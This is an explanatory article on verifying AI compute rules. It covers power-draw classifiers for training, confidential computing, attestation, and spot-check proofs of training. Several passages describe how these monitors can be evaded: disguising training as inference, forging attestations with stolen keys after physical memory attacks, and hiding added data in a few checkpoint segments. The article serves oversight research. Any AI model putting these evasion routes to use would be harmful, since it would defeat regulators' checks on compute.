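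In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the electric current 10 million times a second, for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings included 510 of training and 170 of inference, using 17 families of public language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. The other 250 were of tasks such as sorting numbers, or of an idle chip.

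Their classifier sorted 97 percent of the recordings correctly into training, inference and other work, even though the test used model families it had not seen. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the model's weights, a step that inference lacks. Memory speed limits that step, and the current briefly becomes quieter.

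Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was still about 95 percent accurate with about 38,000 samples a second, less than a two-hundredth of the original rate. A monitoring unit could therefore record much less detail and lose little accuracy.

The 97 percent figure implies about 30 mistakes, but some of them may have been training that the classifier missed, so it does not give the false-positive rate. Even if all of them were other jobs that the classifier took for training, the false-positive rate would be about 7 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp also added a rule to catch more training, which raised the false-positive rate by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points on recordings they had not used to set the rule.

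In both experiments, accuracy fell when the researchers deliberately disguised training as other work.

Both experiments were far smaller than a frontier training run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one server, while a cluster of 100,000 chips has 12,500 such servers. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip. Larger jobs may be easier to recognize, because they produce the kind of network traffic that Huawei Cloud's engineers analyzed. Neither experiment tested chips designed by Google or Amazon. Rahman and Tajdari also did not test inference for many users at once, which is what a chatbot company's largest clusters do when they are not training.

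### Why most alarms could be false

In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97.4 percent of the windows that the classifier flagged were training, partly because 62 percent of all the runs were training. Ordinary jobs make up a much larger share of what a cloud company hosts, so the classifier's flags would probably be correct less often there.

Suppose a provider has 1,000 jobs, 10 of which are training runs, and the classifier classifies each job once. On average, it catches 9.9 of the training runs and wrongly flags 3.06 percent of the other 990 jobs, or about 30. So about 30 of the roughly 40 alarms are false.

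In general, the share of alarms that are correct is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)),

where p is the share of jobs that are training runs, r is the share of training runs that the classifier catches (its recall) and f is the false-positive rate. With p = 0.01, r = 0.989 and f = 0.0306, the result is about 25 percent. To make half of the alarms correct, the provider would need a false-positive rate of 1 percent. To make nine in ten correct, it would need about 0.11 percent.

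These errors matter commercially because 30 customers that had done nothing wrong might have to answer follow-up questions from a possible competitor. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5 percent error rate might be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

A 90-day job contains about 259,000 windows of 30 seconds, so if the provider raised an alarm for every suspicious window, an ordinary job would cause nearly 8,000 false alarms. The provider would have to combine the results over hours or days. This removes random errors, but it does not help with an unusual job that looks like training all the time.

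A better remedy is to check the bill first and run the classifier only on jobs that use enough chips to pass the compute threshold. Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 jobs do, including all 10 training runs. The classifier can then raise false alarms on only the 10 other jobs, and the expected number falls from 30 to 0.3. However, those 10 jobs are probably the big inference services that Rahman and Tajdari did not test, so the true error rate could be much higher. They also belong to the customers with the most valuable secrets.

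The provider could also require two different tests to agree. If their errors were unrelated and the second test was as accurate as the first, the 30 false alarms would fall to about one. But power draw was important in both 2026 experiments, so the two classifiers might well misclassify the same jobs.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that a job is training, and the monitor also has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. They expected a regulator to prefer a low threshold, to miss as few training runs as possible, and a provider to prefer a high one, to avoid bothering its customers. The regulator should set the threshold and require the provider to use it for its own lab too.

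### Checking a declaration

When a developer has declared a job, the provider can check whether the declared work explains the chip-hours used. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out the calculation:

explained chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization).

They recommended assuming high utilization. Otherwise, a developer could run its declared job more efficiently than the monitor expected and use the spare time for a secret one. But with this assumption, an honest developer with a less efficient job can look guilty.

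In the earlier example, 100,000 H100s run for 90 days at 40 percent utilization. The developer uses 216 million chip-hours and correctly declares 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the monitor assumes 50 percent utilization, which Baker and colleagues described as common, the declaration accounts for only about 173 million chip-hours. The other 43 million would be enough for about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, so the developer would appear to have hidden a very large training run.

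To clear itself, the developer might have to explain why its training was inefficient, which would mean disclosing how it had divided the model among the chips. Baker and colleagues suggested that the monitor could base its assumption on what similar clusters achieve in practice and help developers that fall short. That might work if a neutral body provided the help, but if the provider did, a competitor's engineers would be examining the developer's training software.

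A monitor can also compare a job's power or network pattern with the pattern the declared job should produce. To find that pattern, the monitor may have to run the declared job on similar hardware, which requires the developer's code.

A regulator could limit what the declaration reveals by letting the developer choose from three categories: training above the threshold, training below it, or inference. The provider could check that choice against the developer's bill and the classifier's result without asking for the model's size, purpose or completion date.

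The provider might not need to watch inference jobs at all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposed slowing the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the data center. The slow links could still carry users' questions and the model's answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during a big training run.

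A developer that accepted this limit would reveal almost nothing about its work, but it could no longer use its chatbot's chips for training when few people were using the chatbot. Better methods of training over slow connections could make the limit less effective.

### Safety tests

Telemetry cannot show whether a developer has run a required safety test. In a typical test, someone gives the model questions and scores its answers. Telemetry contains neither the questions nor the score, so the test looks like any other inference.

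Even a monitor with more access would face difficulties. Scher and Thiergart pointed out that it has to confirm that the developer tested the right model, that the test protected both sides' secrets and that the test was good. A provider required to check all this would have to see the developer's most sensitive material, unless confidential computing or cryptography could hide it.

The regulator could do the check instead of the provider. A developer would send its test results to the regulator and receive a signed certificate, which the provider would ask for before renting out the chips for a large release. The provider would learn that the regulator had approved the release but would not see the model's score. Heim and colleagues suggested something similar for training, in which the provider would ask for proof that the developer had notified the government.

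### Who sees the readings

Nine readings a second from each of 100,000 chips over 90 days come to about 7 trillion numbers. The monitoring unit doesn't need to keep most of them. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was 98.15 percent accurate with only five seconds of readings, almost as accurate as with 30. The provider could run the classifier on a computer next to the chips, send only the result to the monitoring unit and delete the readings within minutes. It should keep readings that trigger an alarm for longer, because a customer that disputes the alarm will need them.

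The provider can also build the classifier without labeling its customers' jobs. Rahman and Tajdari have published the code for their test programs, and Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings. Engineers could run similar programs on the provider's own clusters and build the classifier from the results.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists workload classification that preserves customers' privacy as an unsolved problem. Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as privacy-preserving because it does not read the model, the training data or the settings. This protects the contents of the job, but a competitor could still learn the timing and efficiency of a training run from the readings. A competitor could learn much less if the readings stayed on the computer next to the chips and only the result of the check left it.

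Whether anyone can trust the result depends on who controls the machines. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warned in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone with full control of a computer can reset, forge or suppress its chips' readings. A cloud customer often lacks that control, but the provider has it over the machines its own lab uses. Google's readings could therefore be decent evidence about Anthropic's jobs but poor evidence about its own Gemini jobs.

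Gargiulo and Kulp proposed that an outside auditor should own the probe on the power cable. To falsify its readings, the operator would have to change the computation itself, which is harder than changing a number in software. The auditor would need access to the building and a way to prevent tampering with the probe. Baker and colleagues suggested that inspectors could examine such readings only on site, with the data center's owner watching, as nuclear inspectors do, so that the readings would never leave the building.

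Monfared and colleagues tested a way to tell whether a chip is busy without using the chip's own readings. An outside computer sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which takes longer if the chip is busy with another job. The delay reveals little beyond how busy the chip is, so a competitor would learn almost nothing about the model. But the puzzles use electricity and computing time that the customer is paying for, and Monfared and colleagues presented the method only as a rough indicator.

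The unit needs only three possible answers for the monthly report described earlier, "yes", "no" and "unclear". Without "unclear", it would have to label every doubtful case "yes" or "no", and would either miss more training runs or accuse more innocent customers.

### What a compute check cannot show

A perfectly accurate classifier would give the same result for a large weather model as for a model that could help someone design a pathogen. Baker and colleagues made a similar point about safety rules in general. A government could confirm that a model stayed below a set limit on compute or test scores, but it would still need separate evidence that the limit addressed the danger.

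Compute thresholds are also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argued that more of a model's ability now comes from how developers run it after training, for instance by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. The thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in Biden's order covered only training. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. The lower figure is a tenth of the EU's threshold.

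Reinforcement learning also makes classification harder. Much of a reinforcement learning run is inference, so a classifier might mislabel one of the most important training runs of the year. The regulator would also have to decide whether the operations used for that inference count toward the threshold.

Ansari still considered compute thresholds useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. This seems right, because compute is easy to count and the count reveals little that the provider doesn't already know. A rule that also covered inference would require much more information. Providers would have to monitor services that millions of people use every day, not just a few training runs a year, and checks on individual requests could expose users' private conversations.

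## Can confidential computing stop the operator from looking?

On an ordinary server, whoever runs the machine can read its memory. A customer can encrypt its files on disk and on the network, but the chips have to decrypt them before computing on them. If Anthropic trained a model on ordinary servers at Google, a Google engineer with enough authority could copy the weights while the job was running.

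Confidential computing runs a job in a hardware-protected area designed to be unreadable to the operator. A provider could then rent out chips, and perhaps check how a customer used them, without seeing the customer's code or data.

### How a protected job starts

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper from the chip maker, describe how the protection works. The server needs a central processor (CPU) from Intel or AMD with protection of its own, as well as Nvidia's AI chips (GPUs). A job starts in five steps:

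1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret signing key into each GPU. No software can read the key.
2. When the server starts, the GPU loads its built-in software only if Nvidia has signed it. The CPU sets up a virtual machine whose memory the operator's own software cannot read.
3. The chips measure the software as it loads, by calculating a short fingerprint of it. Changing a single character would change the fingerprint.
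4. The chips sign a report that contains these measurements. This signed statement is the attestation.
5. The customer compares the report with the fingerprints it expects. If they match, it sends the keys that decrypt its model and data.

Until the last step, the operator holds only encrypted files. The customer can automate the check. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the company's online service, which compares the reports with a list of approved versions.

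Attestation typically happens once, at the start. That suits a developer sending in its keys, but a regulator interested in a 90-day training run would want fresh attestations throughout.

### What the chips encrypt

The CPU encrypts the job's data in main memory. The GPU cannot read this memory directly, so the CPU puts a separately encrypted copy in a shared staging area, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. The data are then unencrypted inside the GPU, but they stay in memory in the same package as the processor, and the GPU blocks outside requests for them.

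A large model also has to send data from one GPU to another. Nvidia's protection for these links has improved with each generation.

| Generation | GPUs in one protected group | Are the links between them encrypted? |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 1 or 8 | No |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Up to 8 | Yes |
| Rubin (NVL72 rack) | 72 | Yes |

Nvidia left encryption out of Hopper's eight-GPU mode to improve performance. It describes a whole Rubin rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as one protected area. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would still need about 1,400 racks, so keeping a frontier training run confidential also depends on encryption between racks.

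The big cloud providers started with much smaller systems. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered protected CPUs, and that Microsoft had recently added protected Nvidia GPUs. Google announced protected H100s in May 2025, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Microsoft and Google both began with one H100 per protected machine, which is enough to run a modest model but not to train a large one. Amazon has relied mainly on its own Nitro hardware. It says Nitro gives its staff no way to log in to customers' machines, but customers have to trust Amazon's design for that.

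All three were due to be among the first clouds with Rubin systems in 2026, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches the Rubin AI Platform*. But a cloud that has the hardware may not sell the protected mode, and a developer would have to ask whether the mode covers its whole cluster.

Nvidia has also started selling the protection directly to frontier developers. It launched Confidential Bare Metal on October 21, 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The developer controls all the software on dedicated servers in another company's data center, while the provider supplies the building and power. This would suit Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX, though neither company seems to have said that it uses the product. SpaceX's own AI business already uses Nvidia's protection to secure its model weights on servers that Dell sells to other companies.

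### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares performance with confidential computing on and off, using the same server with eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid's company, Confidential.ai, sells confidential computing, so it has an interest in reporting low overhead, but they also published unflattering results.

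| Job on eight B200s | Time per training step, off | Time per training step, on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The calculations themselves ran at full speed. All the delay came from encrypting what the GPUs sent each other.

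A 13 percent slowdown would add about 12 days to a 90-day run. In June, SpaceX was charging Anthropic about $3,850 a month per chip. At that price, the extra 12 days on 100,000 chips would cost about $150 million. A developer might accept that cost to protect a $6 billion training method, but probably not for a routine run.

A monitor that compares declared operations with chip-hours would also have to account for the slowdown. If it assumed unprotected speeds, it would find about 12 percent of the developer's chip-hours unexplained, even if the developer had declared everything.

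The slowdown is smaller when running a finished model. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of about 1 to 3 percent for well-configured inference, and Nvidia reported 1 to 7.5 percent on its newer B300. Badly suited software can lose far more, and a standard program that had not been adapted lost 34 to 39 percent of its speed on a single B200. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that an H100 repeatedly switching between models handled 45 to 70 percent more work without protection, mainly because with protection it had to decrypt each model as it loaded.

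An earlier study of training by Lee and colleagues found a much larger slowdown than Asad and Grunseid did. On four GPUs, each training step took 8.7 times as long on average with confidential computing as without it. For GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, each step took almost 42 times as long.

The reason is the number of separate encryptions. In data-parallel training, n GPUs often combine their results by passing pieces around a ring. This takes 2(n − 1) passes, and in each one a GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. If the GPUs combine results k times in a training step, each GPU performs

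4k(n − 1)

encryptions and decryptions. GPT-2 XL combined results 142 times per step, so with four GPUs the total was 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704. When Lee and colleagues sent fewer, larger batches, the slowdown fell to about threefold.

These figures are a poor guide to current chips. Nvidia had not released the software for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues simulated the encryption with their own software. Blackwell chips encrypt their links in hardware, which slows the links by only 10 to 18 percent.

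Traffic between servers may be the larger problem. Normally, a network card reads data straight from the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's protected mode blocked this, so the data had to go through the CPU's encrypted staging area at about 10 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's network cards for its Blackwell racks can carry up to 100 gigabytes per second for each GPU. If every GPU had to send 20 gigabytes to other servers in each training step, the transfer would take at least 2 seconds instead of 0.2. That could seriously slow a job whose steps take a few seconds.

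A new industry standard should let GPUs and network cards exchange encrypted data directly, and the network cards in Rubin systems can encrypt traffic between racks. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of protected training on thousands of chips, so the overhead for a frontier run is unknown.

### What the operator can still see

VentureBeat wrote that Rubin lets companies check a cloud's security cryptographically instead of trusting a contract. That is partly true for code and data, but the provider still knows a lot about the job.

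| Information | Visible to the provider with protection on? | What a safety monitor could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, number of chips, hours | Yes | Counting total compute |
| Power at the cable | Yes | Telling training from inference |
| Amount and timing of network traffic | Yes, between servers | Finding which chips work together |
| Readings from inside the chip | Few or none | Telling training from inference; measuring efficiency |
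| Code, data and model weights | No, if the hardware holds | Checking safety tests and training data |

Encryption hides the contents of a message but not its size or when it was sent. Huawei Cloud's engineers worked out how customers had divided their training jobs without needing the contents, so encrypting the traffic between servers would not have stopped them. Confidential computing also hardly changes a chip's power draw. In one of Asad and Grunseid's inference tests, a protected chip drew 545 watts and an unprotected one drew 577.

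Confidential computing protects a developer's methods much better than its plans, which Google could still infer from the developer's bill. Only a contract or an information barrier can limit how Google uses that knowledge.

Confidential computing also does not stop a provider from cutting off a customer. Nertney and Mandakolathur list removing a customer's network access or power among the attacks it does not cover.

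### Protection from a rival is also protection from a monitor

In protected mode, Nvidia's chips disable their detailed performance counters, because someone could use them to infer what a job is doing. The data center's remote management system receives only basic information about each card's health. Fu and colleagues report that, after the *Energon* experiment, Nvidia advised turning off telemetry in confidential deployments.

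This is good advice for a developer that wants to keep secrets from its provider, but it also deprives a safety monitor of the same readings. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier depends entirely on them. A developer could declare that its 100,000 chips were serving a chatbot while using them to train a new model, and the best-tested method of detecting this would have no readings to analyze.

The monitor could instead use Gargiulo and Kulp's probe around the power cable, which doesn't rely on data reported by the chip. But their classifier was trained on measurements from unprotected chips, and encryption changes the timing of the work, so someone would have to retest it on protected ones.

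For safety tests, which telemetry could not verify anyway, a monitor needs some way to look inside the protected area.

### A checking program inside the protected area

One proposed solution is to run the monitor's software inside the protected area, too. The regulator and the developer agree on a small checking program, which reads whatever it needs and releases only a result. Because the chips measure all the software as it loads, their attestation would show the regulator that the agreed program was running unaltered.

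Suppose a law requires developers to test models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP for an ability to help hackers. The program could count the operations in the training run. It could then load the regulator's encrypted test questions, put them to the model and score the answers. The regulator would learn whether the model had passed without seeing the weights. The developer would not see the questions, and the provider would see neither the weights nor the questions.

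Current products protect a developer's job from the operator, but the checking program also needs protection from the developer. With Confidential Bare Metal, the developer controls all the software on the server and could feed the program a false count of operations or copy the test questions from memory. The program would therefore have to run beneath the developer's software or in a separate protected area, and the attestation would have to cover that arrangement.

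A different chip could do the checking instead. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed "guarantee processor", a small extra chip that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and watches all the instructions and data going in and out. The developer could not reprogram it. But nobody has shown how much it would slow the AI chip down, and Ansari rated chips that measure their own compute as still needing research. He cites one estimate that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years for development, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of the chips were in use.

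Ansari also considered using the counters already in Nvidia's chips. This would be much cheaper, but he judged it the weakest option against cheating because Nvidia designed those counters to find faults, not to resist tampering.

A checking program can report only on the chips where it runs, so the regulator also needs the provider's count of chips. Suppose the bill lists 100,000 H100s and the program has attestations from 98,000. In 90 days, the other 2,000 could perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a little below the EU's threshold. The provider can compare the two counts without learning anything new about the developer.

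### Who should approve the program

No government seems to have set up a procedure for approving such a program. The regulator, the developer and the provider would each have different worries about it.

The regulator has to know that the program answers the question in the law and that the developer cannot fool it. The developer has to know that the program reveals nothing beyond that answer. Both should have to approve the exact version before it runs. The provider needs to know only that the program will not damage its servers or other customers' jobs. It should not write the program or be able to demand changes, because it is a competitor and might be able to slip in a leak.

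To inspect the program, both sides would need its source code. Each could then compile the code on its own computers and compare the resulting program's fingerprint with the one in the chips' attestation. If both fingerprints matched it, both sides would know that the version they had read was the version running. This requires a build process that produces exactly the same file every time, which programmers can arrange but often don't.

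Reviewers miss things when they read code, so the program also needs to be tested. The developer could run it with a harmless model and look for leaks, while the regulator's engineers could try to hide a training run from it. Both tasks are easier if the program is short. The drivers and operating system around it are much larger, and a flaw in either could also undermine the program.

Apple has done something similar for its Private Cloud Compute servers, which handle AI requests from iPhones. It publishes the servers' software for outside researchers to inspect, and a phone sends requests only to servers that can prove they are running a published version. Nvidia says its GPUs will help expand the system. Apple had an easier task because it only had to reassure its users, and did not also have to stop them from deceiving a regulator.

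The two sides would also have to agree on how many questions the program may answer, so the list of questions should be part of what they approve. A single answer of "yes", "no" or "unclear" reveals very little. But if the regulator could keep asking yes-or-no questions, each could halve the remaining possibilities, and 20 questions could separate about a million of them (2^20). A regulator that asked whether the model had more than a trillion parameters, then more than 1.5 trillion, and so on, would soon know its size almost exactly.

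### The operator owns the building

Confidential computing is designed to protect data even if the operator controls all the software on the server. Its guarantees against physical attacks are weaker, and a provider can open its own servers at any time.

In 2025, researchers published several attacks that used a device placed between a processor and its memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice from that October, lists three of them. Wiretap and Battering RAM affected older Intel server processors, and TEE.fail extended the method to newer ones, including the Xeon 6. According to SC Media, the researchers used cheap off-the-shelf electronics to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protection. They could also obtain attestation keys and use them to bypass Nvidia's protection.

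An operator with a stolen attestation key could forge the signed report. The developer would then send the keys to its model to a machine that only appeared to be protected. A provider that trained its own models could also use a forged report to deceive a regulator into believing that the checking program was running when it was not.

Intel replied that its protection was not designed to stop these physical attacks and that the new research did not change its position. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. Nvidia's white paper also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", but it lists protection against basic ones as a goal and gives the example of a device that taps the connection to main memory. Two months after Nvidia updated the paper, the TEE.fail researchers used such a device. A developer that relied on Nvidia's goal would have depended on the CPU makers for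 protection that Intel, at least, had never promised.

Confidential computing is still worth having against casual snooping by a cloud provider that competes with its customer. Without it, an engineer at the provider might be able to copy the customer's model from a keyboard. Copying a protected model would require someone to approve tampering with servers, which is a much bigger step than looking at a bill. Several employees would probably know, and the company would have a hard time calling it an accident.

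Ansari argued that hardware for enforcing AI rules does not need to be impossible to break into, as long as inspectors can tell that someone has tried. Nuclear inspectors rely on the same principle when they put seals on equipment. This approach works better for enforcing rules than for keeping secrets. If an inspector finds a broken seal on a server that Google uses to train Gemini, the regulator can treat it as a violation and investigate, but by the time an inspector finds one on a server that Anthropic rents, Anthropic's training method may already have been stolen.

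Seals may also not be enough against a government. Ansari's *Beyond Training* assessed 20 ways to govern AI models in use and found none adequate against a company backed by a state's resources. A US regulator could reasonably rely on attestation from an inspected data center in Texas, but it should be much more cautious about attestation from a data center in a country that wanted to deceive it.

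### The chip maker has interests too

Even in a sealed building, everyone depends on Nvidia. It puts the secret keys into the chips, signs the software that runs on them, decides which versions are approved and runs the service that checks attestations. If Nvidia signed a version that leaked data, the chips would accept it as genuine.

A customer can check attestations on its own computers instead of using Nvidia's service, but the list of approved versions still comes from Nvidia. Even with the second signature, from Intel or AMD, the customer has to trust both the CPU maker and the GPU maker, because a fault in either chip could expose its work.

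Nvidia has commercial ties to many of the companies that would rely on it. It sells chips to competing developers, and StorageReview quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling Nvidia's infrastructure "the foundation" for his company's work. In November 2025, Nvidia announced it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. It also backs providers, and *Huang* (Dina, 2026) cites a report that it has risked more than $170 billion on "neoclouds", newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Nvidia also releases its own AI models, most recently Nemotron 4 Super, which *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source* (Delgado, 2026) lists among new models for AI agents.

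Nvidia would still have less to gain from spying than a cloud company with a frontier lab. Its chip sales to nearly every developer are worth far more to it than its own models, and one proven leak would give all its customers a reason to buy elsewhere. Nvidia might have less choice if a government demanded access. Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Such a dispute is hard for outsiders to settle because they cannot inspect a finished chip the way they can read a program.

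More open designs would help because outsiders could look for flaws in them. For this reason, the proposal for the guarantee processor recommends building it around a published security design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Outsiders would still need evidence that the factory had made the chip according to the design.

Chips that a provider designs itself are a harder case. Google trains Gemini on its own chips, called TPUs, and also rents them to Anthropic. If a TPU attested that Anthropic's job was safe from the operator, the signature would come from a chip Google designed, running software Google approved, in a building Google controls.

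## Can a developer prove compliance without showing the training run?

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem, because the country under inspection owns the secret, the building and usually the equipment. Under some proposed treaties, a country would hand over warheads for dismantling. Inspectors would need to confirm that each one was real, since the country could otherwise hand over fakes and keep its weapons. But a detailed measurement of a real warhead could reveal its design.

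### Checking a warhead without learning its design

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on an instrument that would give inspectors only a pass or a fail. It would measure the radiation from a sealed container, compare the results with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and turn on a green or red light. Arms-control engineers also call this an information barrier, though theirs consists of electronics and shielding rather than rules for staff.

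The computer inside such a device must hold the secret measurements at least briefly. The host may worry that a hidden component will record them, and the inspectors may worry that a hidden switch will turn on the green light for a fake.

In 2014, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method in which no instrument ever records the secret:

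1. The two sides agree on one genuine warhead as a reference. The inspectors might pick it at random from a deployed missile.
2. The host secretly prepares two identical sets of neutron detectors. Each detector already contains a count, which the host has chosen so that a real warhead will bring it up to a fixed total.
3. The inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object they are testing.
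4. They send neutrons through both objects and read the totals.

Suppose the fixed total is 5,000. A detector behind a thick part of the warhead would register 1,200 neutrons, so the host gives it a starting count of 3,800. A detector behind a thin part would register 3,000, so it starts at 2,000. Both finish at about 5,000, so the inspectors can't tell which part was thicker. A fake would let through different numbers of neutrons, so some totals would be wrong.

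The host could try to cheat by preparing one set of detectors to suit the fake. But it does not know which set will be put behind the fake, so the inspectors would catch the host half the time. After five rounds, its chance of escaping detection would be 1 in 32. In 2016, a team that included Glaser and Goldston tested the idea on metal cubes.

This works because there is a genuine warhead to compare with. Every frontier training run is new, so a verifier has no such reference and has to compare the run with the developer's own records. The verifier can still use the same method of making a random choice after the developer can no longer change anything. The table lists three ways to do this.

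| Method | Largest language model tested | Extra computing | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning random segments | 1 billion parameters | About 1.3% for quick tests, plus the reruns | Code, data and weights, unless the reruns happen on a sealed cluster |
| Rerunning small pieces in protected hardware | 14 billion | 11–36% during training, plus the reruns | Whether the chosen pieces match the records |
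| Zero-knowledge proof of training | 13 billion, with most weights fixed | About 1,000 to 11,000 times the original step | The training procedure, but not the data or weights |

### Fingerprints and spot checks

Developers already save a model's state regularly during training, in case the cluster crashes. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed using these saved states as evidence. The developer would give the verifier a fingerprint of each one, called a commitment, similar to those that chips calculate for the software they load. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the fingerprint.

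Later, the verifier picks a saved state at random and uses the recorded data to train the model from that point. If the developer's records are accurate, the result should closely match the next saved state. The verifier has to allow a small error because tiny rounding differences between chips build up.

Suppose a fraction f of the segments are false, and the verifier checks k segments at random. Each check misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one is

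1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 10 percent of the segments are false, a verifier has about a 65 percent chance of catching the developer with 10 checks and about a 90 percent chance with 22. If only 1 percent are false, the verifier needs about 230 checks to reach 90 percent. A dishonest developer would therefore fit the false part into as few segments as possible.

Checking 22 segments is still a lot of work for a frontier run. If each segment covers one hour on 100,000 H100s, the reruns take 2.2 million chip-hours. That is only about 1 percent of a 90-day run, but a verifier with 1,000 H100s would need three months. One-minute segments would cut this to a day and a half, but the developer would then have to save the model every minute. At 12 bytes per parameter, each saved state of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model takes up about 19 terabytes, so 90 days of them would fill about 2.5 million terabytes.

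*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests that the developer rerun a chosen segment of training on its own cluster, saving the model more often. The verifier would then pick a shorter segment within it, and the two could repeat these steps until the rerun took little enough compute.

They also found a quick test that needs no retraining. A model does unusually well on text it has just been trained on, and the effect fades as training continues. The verifier can therefore check whether each saved state does unusually well on the data that the developer says came just before it. When run on 1 percent of the data, their new tests take about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training.

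The developer must also shuffle its data in an order calculated from a fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing one character of the data would change the order completely, so it would be very hard to invent a second dataset that fits the same saved states.

Choi and colleagues tried several kinds of cheating, mainly on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. Their tests exposed a record that joined two training runs to hide the early data of one, and another with made-up intermediate states. When they secretly added 5 percent computer code to one segment, the memory test missed it, because the verifier cannot test for data it does not know about. But the model's weights had changed by a suspicious amount in that segment, and a rerun confirmed the problem.

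A developer could still add a modest amount of data to a few segments without being detected. That matters for safety because a regulator may be looking for a small collection of dangerous material. The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, because nobody can fix the order of data that the model has not yet produced.

### Who sees the segments

In the version Choi and colleagues tested, the verifier sees the developer's code, data and weights, so a provider with its own AI lab cannot be the verifier.

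Shavit's answer was a "trusted cluster" with no outside connection. The developer would bring the files into the cluster, where software would compare them with the fingerprints, rerun the chosen segments and report whether they matched. The same software could check whether the run had followed the rules, for example by searching the data for hacking tools. The verifier would see only the results and the list of fingerprints, which shows roughly how long the run lasted.

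Both sides would have to trust that cluster, which Scher and Thiergart called "a tall order". It would also need suitable chips. If Anthropic trained a model on Google's TPUs, the verifier would probably have to rerun the segments on TPUs, which Google rents out only in its own cloud.

The provider's contribution could be much smaller. It would tell the verifier which chips the developer had rented and for how long, and let inspectors examine some of them. In Shavit's full proposal, each chip's built-in software would pause at random moments to record a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory. An inspector would read the fingerprints from a few chips, and the developer would have to produce training records that explained them.

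Inspectors would need to check only a few chips to find a very large run. Shavit calculated that checking about 60 of 100,000 H100 chips a year would give a 90 percent chance of finding a secret run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. To find a run of 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to check about 3,000. But many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, some chips would have to be exempt, and Shavit had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling.

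### Rerunning small pieces in protected hardware

Protected hardware, which is designed to keep even a machine's operator from reading a job, could replace the trusted cluster. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who pays a provider to fine-tune (further train) the provider's secret model on the customer's data. The customer wants to know that the provider did the work honestly but is not allowed to see the weights.

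A large model does not fit into the protected memory of one machine, so Jin and colleagues cut the training into blocks. One block might cover 4 of the model's layers for 16 training steps. During training, the provider records fingerprints of the numbers that pass into and out of each block. Afterward, the customer chooses blocks at random, and a protected processor recomputes them and reports whether the results match the fingerprints. The customer can have many blocks checked at once without using any AI chips.

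Jin and colleagues tested this on real protected hardware. Recording the fingerprints slowed training by 11 to 28 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model, depending on block size, and by 18 to 36 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model. For the larger model, recomputing one block took between 30 seconds and two minutes.

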